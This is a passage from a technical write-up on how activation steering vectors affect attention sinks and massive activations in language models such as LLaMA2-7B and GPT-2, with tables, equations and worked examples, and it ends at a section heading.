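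This resembles the collapse of strongly steered models, but repetition alone is poor evidence that a sink has failed. In Cancedda's published example, removing a random tenth of the directions at the same layer also made the model repeat one sentence over and over. Such a removal leaves about 95% of a vector's length, so most of the massive activation should have survived.

### Models that barely need their massive activations

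The early zeroing tests covered only two models, both from the Llama 2 family. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated them on 17 models with the begin-of-text marker in place. The table gives WikiText perplexities for some of these models.

| Model | Normal | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
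| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |

Perplexity rose by about 11% or less in eight of the 17 models and by 10 to 25 times in three others. The remaining six became useless. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did far worse than a uniform guess because they confidently predicted wrong tokens. Setting the values to their averages made practically no difference in any model, which supports that part of the early result.

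Neither model family nor size predicts how much harm zeroing massive activations does. All three Llama models failed, but in the Gemma 3 family, zeroing barely affected the 1B and 12B models while raising the 4B model's perplexity 25-fold. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models whose massive activations appear abruptly, stay level and then disappear abruptly, as in LLaMA-2-7B. Gemma-7B is an exception.

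Zeroing massive activations may have been harmless in some models because later layers restored them. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, where they first appeared, but massive activations build up over many layers in OPT and Phi-2 and rise in several steps in Falcon-2-11B. The evidence of real tolerance is clearer for GPT-2, where the massive activation appears in one large jump and the sink keeps about two thirds of its attention even when the keys are computed without the massive coordinates.

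Somewhat weaker sinks are not always harmful. Shi and colleagues let the first token's nearly constant vector vary more without deleting the massive activation. This weakened the sinks and improved performance on several tasks.

### Do massive activations cause sinks?

The best evidence that massive activations cause attention sinks comes from *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the begin-of-text token and left every other token alone. The token's norm, which normally grows to a hundred times that of the others, stayed within twice theirs. The share of heads that gave the token at least 30% of their attention fell from between 85% and 100% to zero.

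Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M gave similar results, but their massive activations form in more than one stage, and the researchers had to remove every stage to get the full effect. In Pythia 410M, capping the largest values at lower levels generally weakened the sinks more, though the relation was uneven. The researchers also report cases where sinks survived the intervention.

Removing the MLP's output takes away everything the MLP wrote for that token, not only the massive values, but it does show that the trained LLaMA3 8B depends on this step for its sinks. A separate question is whether a model needs massive activations to learn sinks at all. Sun, Canziani and colleagues answered it by training 7-billion-parameter models with different designs.

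| Change in design or training | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current token | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
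| A gate on each head that is the same for all tokens | 10.1 | 41% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm. Massive activations therefore lose their usual function, and the model with DynamicTanh hardly develops any. It still uses the first token as a sink, in more heads than the standard model does. By contrast, the model in the last row has massive activations ten times larger than normal and far fewer sinks, although its sink count may be too low because it was measured on short texts. Perplexity was about the same in all seven models.

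Models can therefore learn sinks in more than one way. Standard pre-norm models use massive activations to form them, and a trained model can't switch to another method when those activations are removed. Steering acts on trained models, so the result from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is more relevant to a standard Llama model. A model with a different normalization scheme could have sinks but no massive activations for steering to disturb.

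### Two further accounts of what massive activations do

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a theoretical paper from ICML 2026, argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and ordinary tokens. In the paper's key experiment, the attention sinks came back when the researchers suppressed the massive activations entirely and also removed the sink token's value vector.

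This result suggests that losing a massive activation need not destroy the sink directly. A plausible explanation is that the first token's value vector is no longer close to zero, so the token passes unwanted content to every token that attends to it. That content changes the later tokens' hidden states, and therefore their queries, which no longer match the sink's key. Removing the value vector would prevent this. If this explanation is right, some of the damage in the zeroing experiments came from the unwanted content rather than from the loss of the sink.

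Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the usual order of cause and effect. They look at training, where a model adjusts its weights according to gradients that flow backward from the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$. For one head, the gradient that reaches the value vector $u_s$ of token $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

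Here $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If thousands of tokens attend to the first token, their gradients can accumulate at it. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the length of its input vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's gradient would therefore shrink about 150 times more than an ordinary token's. Chen and colleagues propose that models learn massive activations because the large norm protects training from gradients concentrated at the first token.

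In models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, a modification called V-scale, which reduces the gradients that flow through the value vectors, shrank the massive activations considerably but left the sinks in place. A control version that changes only the backward pass also did this. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a gate on the attention output weakened the gradient concentration, the massive activations and the sinks together.

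The control is good evidence that gradient pressure contributes to massive activations, at least in small Llama-like models. This is compatible with the experiments on finished models, because training may produce a large norm for one reason and later layers may then come to depend on it for another. The timing of sinks and massive activations during training is inconclusive. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that both appeared in Pythia around step 1,000, but their earliest checkpoints were at steps 1 and 1,000, too far apart to show which came first.

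### Inferences for steering

These experiments help narrow down what a steering vector could break, although none of them added one. A vector added after the emergence layer leaves the massive values in place, so replacing them with their averages is a closer comparison than zeroing them. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies so much between texts that this replacement often shifted it by 100 or more, with no effect on perplexity. A steering vector of length 20 could shift it by at most 20, and only if it pointed entirely along that coordinate. The zeroing results matter more for vectors added before the emergence layer, because these might stop the massive activation from forming.

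Deleting the first tokens from the cache is the closer comparison for a steering vector that changes the queries of ordinary tokens, since both reduce attention to a sink whose massive activation is intact. But deletion is much more severe because it removes the sink completely, for every head in every layer, while steering acts only from the steered layer onward and may leave the sink with some of its attention. The cache results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm steering does by weakening sinks than to an estimate of it.

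Damage to sinks or massive activations that leaves GPT-2 working could make a Llama or Mistral model fail, so steering results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. To test whether broken sinks cause a steered model to collapse, researchers can first run the same model without steering and delete the sink from its cache. If the text stays fluent, losing the sink probably doesn't explain the collapse by itself.

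## What happens when the vector is added to the sink token itself?

A method that steers the whole prompt also adds the vector to the sink token. This should have little effect after the layer where the massive activation emerges, but a strong vector added before that layer could stop the activation from forming. This prediction follows from the equations, while the available measurements come from experiments that changed the first token by other means or steered many tokens at once.

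### The same vector before and after the emergence layer

Suppose the sink token's vector after the emergence layer is 50 times as long as an ordinary token's, and the steering vector is three times as long as an ordinary token's and at right angles to the sink's. Adding the steering vector then rotates the sink's vector by arctan(3/50), or 3.4°. In LLaMA2-7B, where the sink's vector is about 150 times as long as an ordinary token's, the rotation would be only 1.1°.

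Before the emergence layer, the first token has about the same norm as any other, so the same vector turns it by arctan 3, or 72°. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activation scales with $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the token and the MLP's trigger direction. If the token starts out perfectly aligned with that direction and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, the MLP writes $1/(1+r^2)$ of the usual value, where $r$ is the steering vector's norm divided by the token's. The table applies this formula to a sink that normally reaches 50 times the ordinary norm.

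| Length of the vector, relative to an ordinary token | Turn if added after emergence | Turn if added just before the MLP | Massive activation the MLP then writes | Sink's final turn from its usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6° | 27° | 80% | 0.7° |
| 1 | 1.1° | 45° | 50% | 2.3° |
| 3 | 3.4° | 72° | 10% | 31° |
| 10 | 11° | 84° | 1% | 87° |

The last column shows that the massive activation can still form after a large turn before the MLP. At a relative length of 1, the MLP writes only half the usual value, but that is still 25 times an ordinary token's norm and much larger than the steering vector. This protection disappears somewhere between relative lengths of 3 and 10.

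The real threshold is probably lower, because the MLP's gating function passes a smaller share of its input as that input shrinks, and because a token that starts out imperfectly aligned has less margin. A vector of fixed length is relatively stronger in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector of length 8 has $r$ ≈ 0.5 at layer 15 but about 4 at layer 2.

### What a small turn does to the key and value

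A turn of 3.4° still has some effect, because the sink's key and value vectors are unusually short. Both depend linearly on the normalized hidden state. If the steering vector is at right angles to the sink's vector and turns it by an angle $\varphi$, the new logit and value are therefore

$$\ell' = \cos\varphi\;\ell_{\text{sink}} + \sin\varphi\;\ell_v, \qquad u' = \cos\varphi\;u_{\text{sink}} + \sin\varphi\;u_v$$

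Here $\ell_v$ and $u_v$ are the logit and value the token would have if the steering vector were its entire hidden state. At 3.4°, the cosine is 0.998 and the sine is 0.06. A sink with a logit of 7 among a thousand tokens with logits of 0 receives 52% of the attention. This share changes noticeably, but the sink is far from lost: the share falls to about 45% if $\ell_v$ is −5 and rises to about 59% if $\ell_v$ is 5.

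The value vector changes more in relative terms because the sink's own value is close to zero. The added 6% of $u_v$ may well be longer than the original value vector. A head that gives the sink 90% of its attention would then add about 5% of $u_v$ to its output for every token. The steering vector stays in the first token's residual stream, so this happens in each later layer too. When a method steers all tokens, this indirect contribution is probably small compared with the vector that each token receives directly.

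### Vectors that cancel the massive coordinates

The sink is much less safe from a vector with a large component on the massive coordinates and the opposite sign. Let the added vector be $-\beta h + w$, where $h$ is the sink's vector and $w$ is at right angles to it. For $\beta$ below 1, the sink turns by

$$\varphi = \arctan\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\beta)\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Shortening the sink's vector does no harm by itself, because RMSNorm restores the length, but the same $w$ turns a shorter vector further. If $\beta$ = 0.9 and the norm of $w$ is three times an ordinary token's, the turn grows from 3.4° to 31°. Once $\beta$ exceeds 1, the sink's vector and its key both reverse, so a logit of 7 becomes roughly −7 and the token no longer acts as a sink.

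To cancel the sink token's massive activation, the steering vector must be nearly as long as the sink's vector. A flaw in how the vector is computed could produce one that long. Suppose a mean-difference vector for LLaMA2-7B is averaged over all tokens, and the target texts have 40 tokens while the contrasting texts have 20. The first token's value of 2,622 on the largest massive coordinate adds about 66 to the target average and 131 to the contrasting average. The difference of about −66 is more than three times the norm of an ordinary token, and the second massive coordinate shifts in the same proportion. With $\alpha$ = 10, the vector would cancel a quarter of the massive activation, and with $\alpha$ = 40 all of it, though it would disrupt ordinary tokens at a much smaller $\alpha$. Recording only the last token of each text, or leaving out the first token, avoids the problem.

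Some methods rotate each hidden state toward a target direction instead of adding a vector. As Aparin and Gaintseva point out, these methods preserve each token's own norm rather than giving all tokens the same norm. The sink token's large norm then doesn't protect it, because a 30° rotation turns its hidden state by 30°, just as it would any other token's. In LLaMA2-7B, rotating the sink by 30° is equivalent to adding a vector with a norm of about 1,600.

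*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studies a Llama-based model that transcribes speech from sound and video and has additional sinks in the middle of its input. The paper reports that rotating two of these sink tokens toward the nearest non-sink token removed both their massive activations and the attention they attracted.

### Direct changes to the first token

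The closest measured comparison between changes made before and after the massive activation forms comes from GPT-2 small. Ran-Milo and colleagues nearly eliminated the sink by giving the first token the embedding of position 2. This in effect added a fixed vector, the difference between the two position embeddings, before the first MLP.

Their two swaps of position signals came after that MLP. Each swap replaced one component of the MLP's output $m_1$, along the signal for position 1, with an equally long component along the signal for position 2:

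$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - a\,\hat u_1 + a\,\hat u_2, \qquad a = m_1\cdot\hat u_1$$

Swapping the MLP-processed signals also nearly abolished the sink. The swap removed most of the sink token's massive coordinates, so it was equivalent to adding a vector that cancels them. Position 2 received the opposite change, which gave it the sink's signal and made it compete for attention.

Swapping the raw embeddings left the sink almost intact, but this is weaker evidence that sinks withstand large added vectors. Most of the MLP's output lies in the massive coordinates, so the component along the raw embedding was probably small, and so was the length $a$ of the change.

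A large change before the emergence layer doesn't always destroy the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the begin-of-text marker with the token at position 16. This replaced the first token's entire embedding, yet in Llama-2-7B the first position's sink score fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. The early layers turn nearly any ordinary first token toward the trigger direction, and they might partly correct for an added vector too. But a steering vector taken from a middle layer may look nothing like a token embedding, so the correction could fail.

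Some Gemma models depend much more on the marker itself. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that, for a short test sentence without the marker, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had no massive activations. The Gemma 3 models still had them, but they were much smaller. A vector that makes the marker unrecognizable in an early layer might therefore do more damage in the older Gemma models than in Llama.

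Changing what the sink token contains can also be harmless or even useful. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the beginning-of-text token attend to the whole prompt at one layer, so its hidden state took in information about the input. This weakened the sink and moved attention toward tokens with content. In all four models tested, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

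Zhu and colleagues also tested SinkTrack, an earlier method that injects features of the context into the sink at every fifth layer, starting with layer 5. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points in one model and fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points in the other three. Neither method adds a large steering vector, but both show that a model can keep working when its sink token doesn't have its usual content.

### Editing hidden states before a sink forms

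Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested whether changing the hidden states at one layer alters sinks in later layers. They treated a prompt's hidden states as a matrix with one row per token, subtracted the average row and split the rest into directions of variation, each with a singular value that measures its strength. They then changed the 32 largest singular values but kept the directions, the average row and the total variation unchanged.

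For Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the edit came from the difference between prompts whose sinks were about to form and prompts whose sinks were further from forming. For GPT-OSS, it came from comparing prompts with strong and weak later sinks. Each edit was applied in both directions to measure the difference in later sink strength, with random edits of the same size as controls.

| Model | Size of the edit, relative to all hidden states | Difference in later sink strength |
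|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | −0.008 |
| GLM-Z1 | 2.5% | −0.015 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.5% | +0.056 |

All three differences were larger than nearly all differences from random edits, and the one in GPT-OSS was positive for all 30 test prompts. But the first two were small, and their sign was surprising because making the hidden states look more like those of prompts about to form a sink weakened the sink. In Qwen2.5, attention to the first token fell by 0.021 at the next layer. The change in each head's attention closely followed the change in how well queries matched the first token's key, but did not follow the length of that token's value vector.

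Adding the same vector to every token changes only the average row, which Yang and Song held fixed in these edits. Their results show that sinks are sensitive to the hidden states that precede them, but not what steering every token this way would do. Steering the first token alone would change the part of the matrix that they edited.

They also found that later layers can alter an edit considerably. When they applied the Qwen2.5 edit one layer earlier, it was slightly larger by the time it reached the original layer, but it pointed in a very different direction (cosine similarity 0.18). The 72° calculation therefore strictly applies only to a vector added just before the MLP that writes the massive activation. A vector added several layers earlier may have changed considerably by the time it reaches that MLP.

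The sink doesn't always begin at the emergence layer. On 40 of 50 prompts, Qwen3 formed a sink at layer 7, just after the massive activation appeared at layer 6 (numbering the layers from zero). On the other 10, it already had one at layer 3. In those prompts, the first token attracted attention before its vector had the full massive activation, so a steering vector could weaken the early sink directly by changing the first token's key. The massive activation might then restore the sink a few layers later. Yang and Song could not run the same analysis on Llama or Gemma, whose sinks form too early.

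### Cancellation at the first position

Activation addition (2023) was the first method to compute steering vectors for language models without optimization. Its developers ran GPT-2 XL on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the hidden states at one layer. They subtracted one set from the other, position by position, and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden states of a new prompt, starting at its first token.

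The steering vector still added nothing to the first token. Every prompt began with the same end-of-text marker, so the first token's hidden state was identical in both prompts and the difference was exactly zero. In a model without a fixed first token, the two states would cancel only approximately.

The developers also tried adding ten times the "Love" activations without subtracting anything, and the completions were not loving. This probably did not disrupt the sink, because the first token received ten extra copies of its own vector. That made the vector 11 times as long without changing its direction, and LayerNorm removes the difference in length. The failure more likely came from the other positions.

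GPT-2 XL could still produce usable text under very strong steering at a couple of positions when the first token was left unchanged. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was about as long as the hidden states it changed, and it still worked well at ten times that length. At 2,000 times, one completion was still mostly grammatical. But another vector produced broken text at a coefficient of 100, and a vector for weddings often made the text incoherent at a coefficient of 1 when added to the last tokens of the prompt. Steered text can therefore break down even when the sink token's own vector is intact.

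Most mean-difference methods lack this built-in cancellation, because they use one vector for all positions.

### How much steering a model tolerates at different positions

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the limit on steering strength depends on which tokens receive the vector. They steered Gemma-2B-IT at layers 9 and 13 and LLaMA2-7B-Chat at layers 16 and 24, using mean-difference vectors computed from activations at the last prompt token. For each choice of tokens, they looked for the smallest multiple of the vector at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition.

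| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Both placements with low limits include the first token, while both with high limits leave it out. The low-limit placements presumably include it since they add the vector to every prompt token and the method description makes no exception for the first. The pattern fits the idea that steering the sink breaks the model, but it doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because steering the whole prompt also changes every other prompt token.

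A trade-off between steering strength and the number of steered positions could explain much of the gap. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derived conditions under which strong steering at one position has nearly the same effect on attention output as weaker steering at several. Across four models and five tasks, they steered only a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token. This often kept much of the intended behaviour and harmed general abilities less than steering throughout.

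The number of steered tokens can't be the whole explanation, however. Gao and colleagues let the models generate up to 32 tokens, and steering all of them had the same limit as steering only the last prompt token. Prompt steering distorts the question as well as the sink, whereas output steering leaves the prompt's keys and values intact, so each new token can still attend to the original question.

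A rough calculation suggests that adding the vector to the first token is unlikely to be what breaks LLaMA2-7B. If an ordinary token has a norm of 20, the steering vector, which is the difference between two averages, has a norm of at most about 40, or 200 when multiplied by 5. Adding a vector of that length to a sink with a norm of about 3,040 turns the sink by less than 4°, whatever the vector's direction. The turn would stay below 8° even if ordinary norms were twice as large. On an ordinary token, the same vector could be up to ten times as long as the hidden state. An experiment could check this by steering every prompt token except the first and comparing the breaking point with the limit of 5.

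## What happens to attention when the vector is added to all the other tokens?

Strong steering can disturb an attention sink even when its massive activation stays intact, because attention to the sink also depends on how well the queries of ordinary tokens match its key. In LLaMA2-7B, a steering vector as long as an ordinary hidden state rotates the sink token's hidden state by at most about 0.4°, but it rotates an ordinary token's hidden state by 45° if the two are perpendicular. The equations for a single attention head give the size and direction of the effect on attention. The closest published measurement comes from experiments that steered queries instead of the residual stream.

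### How the sink's logit gap shrinks

Take an ordinary token with hidden state $h$ and a steering vector at right angles to it that is $r$ times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem their sum has length $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so RMSNorm returns

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\alpha v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\tilde h+\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\tilde v$$

where $\tilde h$ and $\tilde v$ are the vectors that RMSNorm would return for $h$ and $v$ alone. The two weights are the cosine and sine of $\varphi=\arctan r$, the angle by which the token turns. The steering vector's weight is 0.71 at $r$ = 1 and 0.95 at $r$ = 3.

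A head multiplies this normalized vector by a fixed matrix to get the query, so the query is the same mixture:

$$q_i'=\cos\varphi\;q_i+\sin\varphi\;q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the query that the steering vector would produce if it were the entire hidden state. It is the same for every steered token, so all the queries in a head turn toward it as $r$ grows. If two queries are as long as $q_v$ and start at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.5 at $r$ = 1 and 0.9 at $r$ = 3.

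Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with sinks, the gap between the sink's logit and those of other tokens is large and consistent across inputs. If $g$ is this gap before steering, the gap afterward is

$$g'=\cos\varphi\;g+\sin\varphi\;g_v$$

where $g_v$ is the gap that $q_v$ would give by itself, or the vector's own gap. Steering always shrinks the original gap. The vector's own gap can be positive or negative, and it can also be close to zero.

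If $n$ ordinary tokens all have the same logit, the sink's share of the attention is

$$A=\frac{e^{g'}}{e^{g'}+n}$$

so it keeps more than half as long as $g'$ is larger than $\ln n$. The logits of real tokens differ, and then the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials takes the place of $\ln n$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this general form and describes the share left for the other tokens as a gate. Since the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is roughly that share times a weighted average of the other tokens' values.

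### A worked example

Suppose a head has 100 ordinary tokens with equal logits and a sink whose logit is 8 higher. The table shows the sink's share of attention for a vector that matches all keys equally well and for two vectors that match some keys much better than others.

| Relative strength $r$ | Vector's own gap is 0 | Vector's own gap is +8 | Vector's own gap is −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
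| 0.5 | 93% | 99.8% | 26% |
| 1 | 74% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 99.6% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | less than 0.001% |

With a neutral vector, the sink loses attention gradually as $r$ increases. The ordinary tokens together receive 3% of the attention without steering, 26% at $r$ = 1 and 89% at $r$ = 3. If the tokens' average value vector stayed the same, the head's output would grow about eightfold at $r$ = 1 and 27-fold at $r$ = 3, according to the gate formula.

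A vector with a gap of −8 does the same damage at much lower strength. At $r$ = 1 the two terms cancel, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all 101 tokens. Above $r$ = 1, the sink receives less attention than any other token. With a gap of +8, the head puts almost all its attention on the sink. A head that normally retrieves something for certain tokens could then no longer do so, and its output would be close to zero for every token.

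These differences are large at strengths people use. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower vector produced gibberish at about $r$ = 0.7. At that strength, the sink in the example would keep 88% of the attention with a neutral vector but only 7% with a gap of −8. Shrinkage alone is therefore a weak explanation for a collapse at $r$ = 0.7, at least in heads with a strong sink. The vector would also have to push the queries away from the sink's key.

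### When attention spreads and when it collapses

If both $g$ and $g_v$ are larger than $\ln n$ (4.6 for 100 tokens), the sink keeps most of the attention at any strength, because the sine and cosine of an angle between 0° and 90° add up to at least 1. If $g_v$ is below $\ln n$, the sink loses its majority at some strength. If $g_v$ is negative, the sink's logit falls to the level of the others at $r = g/|g_v|$. For example, if $g = 8$ and $g_v = -4$, this happens at $r = 2$.

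Attention can also collapse onto an ordinary token. Suppose the vector's query gives one ordinary token a logit of 8 and every other token, including the sink, a logit of 0. At $r$ = 3, that token would receive about 95% of the attention. Whether attention spreads or collapses depends on how unevenly the shared query $q_v$ matches the keys, which cannot be inferred from the vector's length.

A random vector should be nearly neutral. For any head, the gap is the dot product of the normalized hidden state with a fixed vector $p$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this equals $64\,\lVert p\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $p$, so its gap is about $\lVert p\rVert$ in magnitude. If ordinary hidden states have a cosine of 0.2 with $p$ and a gap of 8, then $\lVert p\rVert$ is about 0.6, and so is the typical gap of a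 random vector.

Mean-difference vectors may also be fairly neutral in many heads, even though they aren't random. If ordinary tokens match the sink through a direction that their hidden states share, subtracting one average from another should remove most of that direction. A vector made from the average of one set of texts, with nothing subtracted, would keep it and might strengthen the sink. These are predictions from the equations, and a given vector could still have a large gap in particular heads. Each head has its own query matrix, so one vector can strengthen the sink in one head and weaken it in another, and these changes could cancel out in an average over all heads.

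### Longer texts and weaker sinks

The number of tokens matters because the sink competes with all of them for attention. With a gap of 8 and a neutral vector, the sink's share falls to one half at about $r$ = 1.4 in a text of 100 tokens, but at about $r$ = 0.6 in a text of 1,000. Gu and colleagues found that even without steering, their measure of sinks tends to fall as texts get longer, especially when a token needs a larger share of attention to count as a sink. Strong steering should therefore do more harm in long conversations, unless heads have larger gaps in them.

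The sink in the worked example is also stronger than a typical one. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures how much attention each head gives to its most-attended token, using 15 prompts and roughly the last ten layers of each model. It reports log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that token's share of attention to the combined share of all other tokens. In the worked example, the log-odds are 8 − ln 100, or about 3.4.

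| Model | Median log-odds | Equivalent share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3.4 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.36 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.18 | 76% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | 56% |

A head whose sink starts with 76% of the attention among 100 equal tokens has a gap of 5.8. With a neutral vector, the sink's share would fall to 64% at $r$ = 0.5, 53% at $r$ = 0.7, 37% at $r$ = 1 and 6% at $r$ = 3. Heads like this would change noticeably at much smaller $r$ than the strong sink in the example.

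Choi and colleagues also proved that when steering or anything else changes the logits, a sink's log-odds can't fall by more than the largest change in the logit gap between the sink and any other token. A sink with log-odds of 1.18 is therefore certain to keep at least half of the attention only if no gap changes by more than 1.18.

Their own experiments concern fine-tuning that turned language models into models that also process images. In the five models they studied most closely, the median largest gap change was between 2.1 and 5.0, so the limit often gave no protection. After fine-tuning, one of these models, InternVL3, put only 0.005% of its late-layer attention on the first token. Yet it scored just 8.9 percentage points below the comparison language model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A model can evidently work with almost no attention on its first token.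 But training may have adapted the rest of InternVL3 to this or moved the sink to another position, and a steered model gets no such training.

### When the keys are steered too

The worked example changes only the queries. This is accurate when one steers only the last token of the prompt. When one steers only the output, it is also accurate for the prompt's keys, which stay the same. But most methods steer many tokens, and Zhu and Zhu point out that changing a token's hidden state changes both its key and its value.

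If all ordinary tokens have the same $r$, the logit from token $i$ to an ordinary token $j$ becomes

$$\ell_{ij}'=\cos^2\!\varphi\;\ell_{ij}+\frac{\cos\varphi\sin\varphi\,(q_i\cdot k_v+q_v\cdot k_j)+\sin^2\!\varphi\;q_v\cdot k_v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $k_v$ is the key that the steering vector would produce alone. The sink's key hardly changes, so its logit still follows the simpler formula:

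$$\ell_{i1}'=\cos\varphi\;\ell_{i1}+\sin\varphi\;\frac{q_v\cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Steered keys become more alike, as steered queries do. The differences between ordinary tokens' logits now shrink by a factor of $\cos^2\varphi$, to 80% of their original size at $r$ = 0.5, 50% at $r$ = 1 and 10% at $r$ = 3. A head that loses its sink is then also much less able to pick out the right ordinary token, so its attention spreads more evenly.

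The sink's key also matters more because steering the residual stream doesn't shift all the keys equally. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) proved that adding the same vector to every key in a head leaves attention unchanged, because all the logits change by the same amount and the softmax ignores uniform shifts. But when the vector is added to the residual stream, RMSNorm passes on a large part of it for ordinary tokens and almost none of it for the sink, so the other keys move relative to the sink's.

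Steering the keys will probably weaken most sinks further. *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that the average key and the average query pointed in broadly opposite directions in every head it examined, which suggests that ordinary tokens' logits tend to be negative. Suppose the sink has a logit of 4 and the ordinary tokens have −4, again a gap of 8. Steering with a neutral vector multiplies the sink's logit by $\cos\varphi$ and the others by $\cos^2\varphi$. The sink's share falls to 56% at $r$ = 1 and 5% at $r$ = 3, compared with 74% and 11% when the keys are unsteered.

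At very high strength, attention collapses onto the sink if $q_v$ matches the sink's key $k_1$ much better than it matches $k_v$. If it matches $k_v$ much better, attention leaves the sink and spreads over all the steered tokens. The gap between these two matches depends only on the vector and the sink, unlike the vector's own gap in the simpler formula, which depends on the text's original keys. The final gap should therefore be almost the same for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a similar limit for the final scores, which stop depending on the prompt as strength grows. They also found that the model's prediction loss levels off at high strength, as expected once the normalized hidden state is nearly all steering vector.

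### Biases, query-key normalization and rotary positions

Steering can't shrink a query bias, so sinks are better protected in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, which have query biases, than in Llama, which doesn't. If half of the gap of 8 came from a query bias, then with a neutral vector and unsteered keys, the sink would still have 90% of the attention at $r$ = 1 and 66% at $r$ = 3.

Some models rescale each query and key to a fixed size before comparing them. Choi and colleagues list Qwen3 as doing this separately for each head, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 don't do it at all. This step can undo part of the shrinkage. If a head's query matrix maps the steering vector to nearly zero, the query keeps its direction and only gets shorter, and rescaling then restores it completely. In general, what matters is the strength within the head's own query space:

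$$r_q=r\,\frac{\lVert q_v\rVert}{\lVert q_i\rVert}$$

If $q_v$ is a third as long as $q_i$ and at right angles to it, $r_q$ is only 1 at $r$ = 3, and a sink with a gap of 8 would keep 74% of the attention instead of 11%. The learned scales applied after rescaling would change these figures somewhat. If $q_v$ is longer than $q_i$, the rescaled query turns toward $q_v$ without growing. Olmo 3 rescales all heads in a layer by a single factor, so it does little to correct a query that shrinks in one head unless the queries in the other heads shrink too.

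The position-dependent rotation of queries and keys in Llama and Qwen doesn't change their lengths, so the factor $\cos\varphi$ stays the same. But the match between $q_v$ and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens. The vector's own gap can therefore vary along the text, and steering might weaken the sink for nearby tokens while strengthening it for distant ones. Even if all steered keys were identical before rotation, they would differ afterward, so attention could concentrate on tokens at a certain distance instead of spreading evenly. For the same reason, a uniform shift in the keys cancels exactly only if it comes after the rotation.

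The calculations also assume that the steering vector is at right angles to each hidden state. Under that assumption, a token's cosine with its original direction is 0.71 at $r$ = 1. It rises to 0.81 if the vector and the hidden state have a cosine of 0.3, and falls to 0.59 if their cosine is −0.3. This angle matters less than the vector's own gap, which can change the outcome entirely.

### Measurements from steered queries

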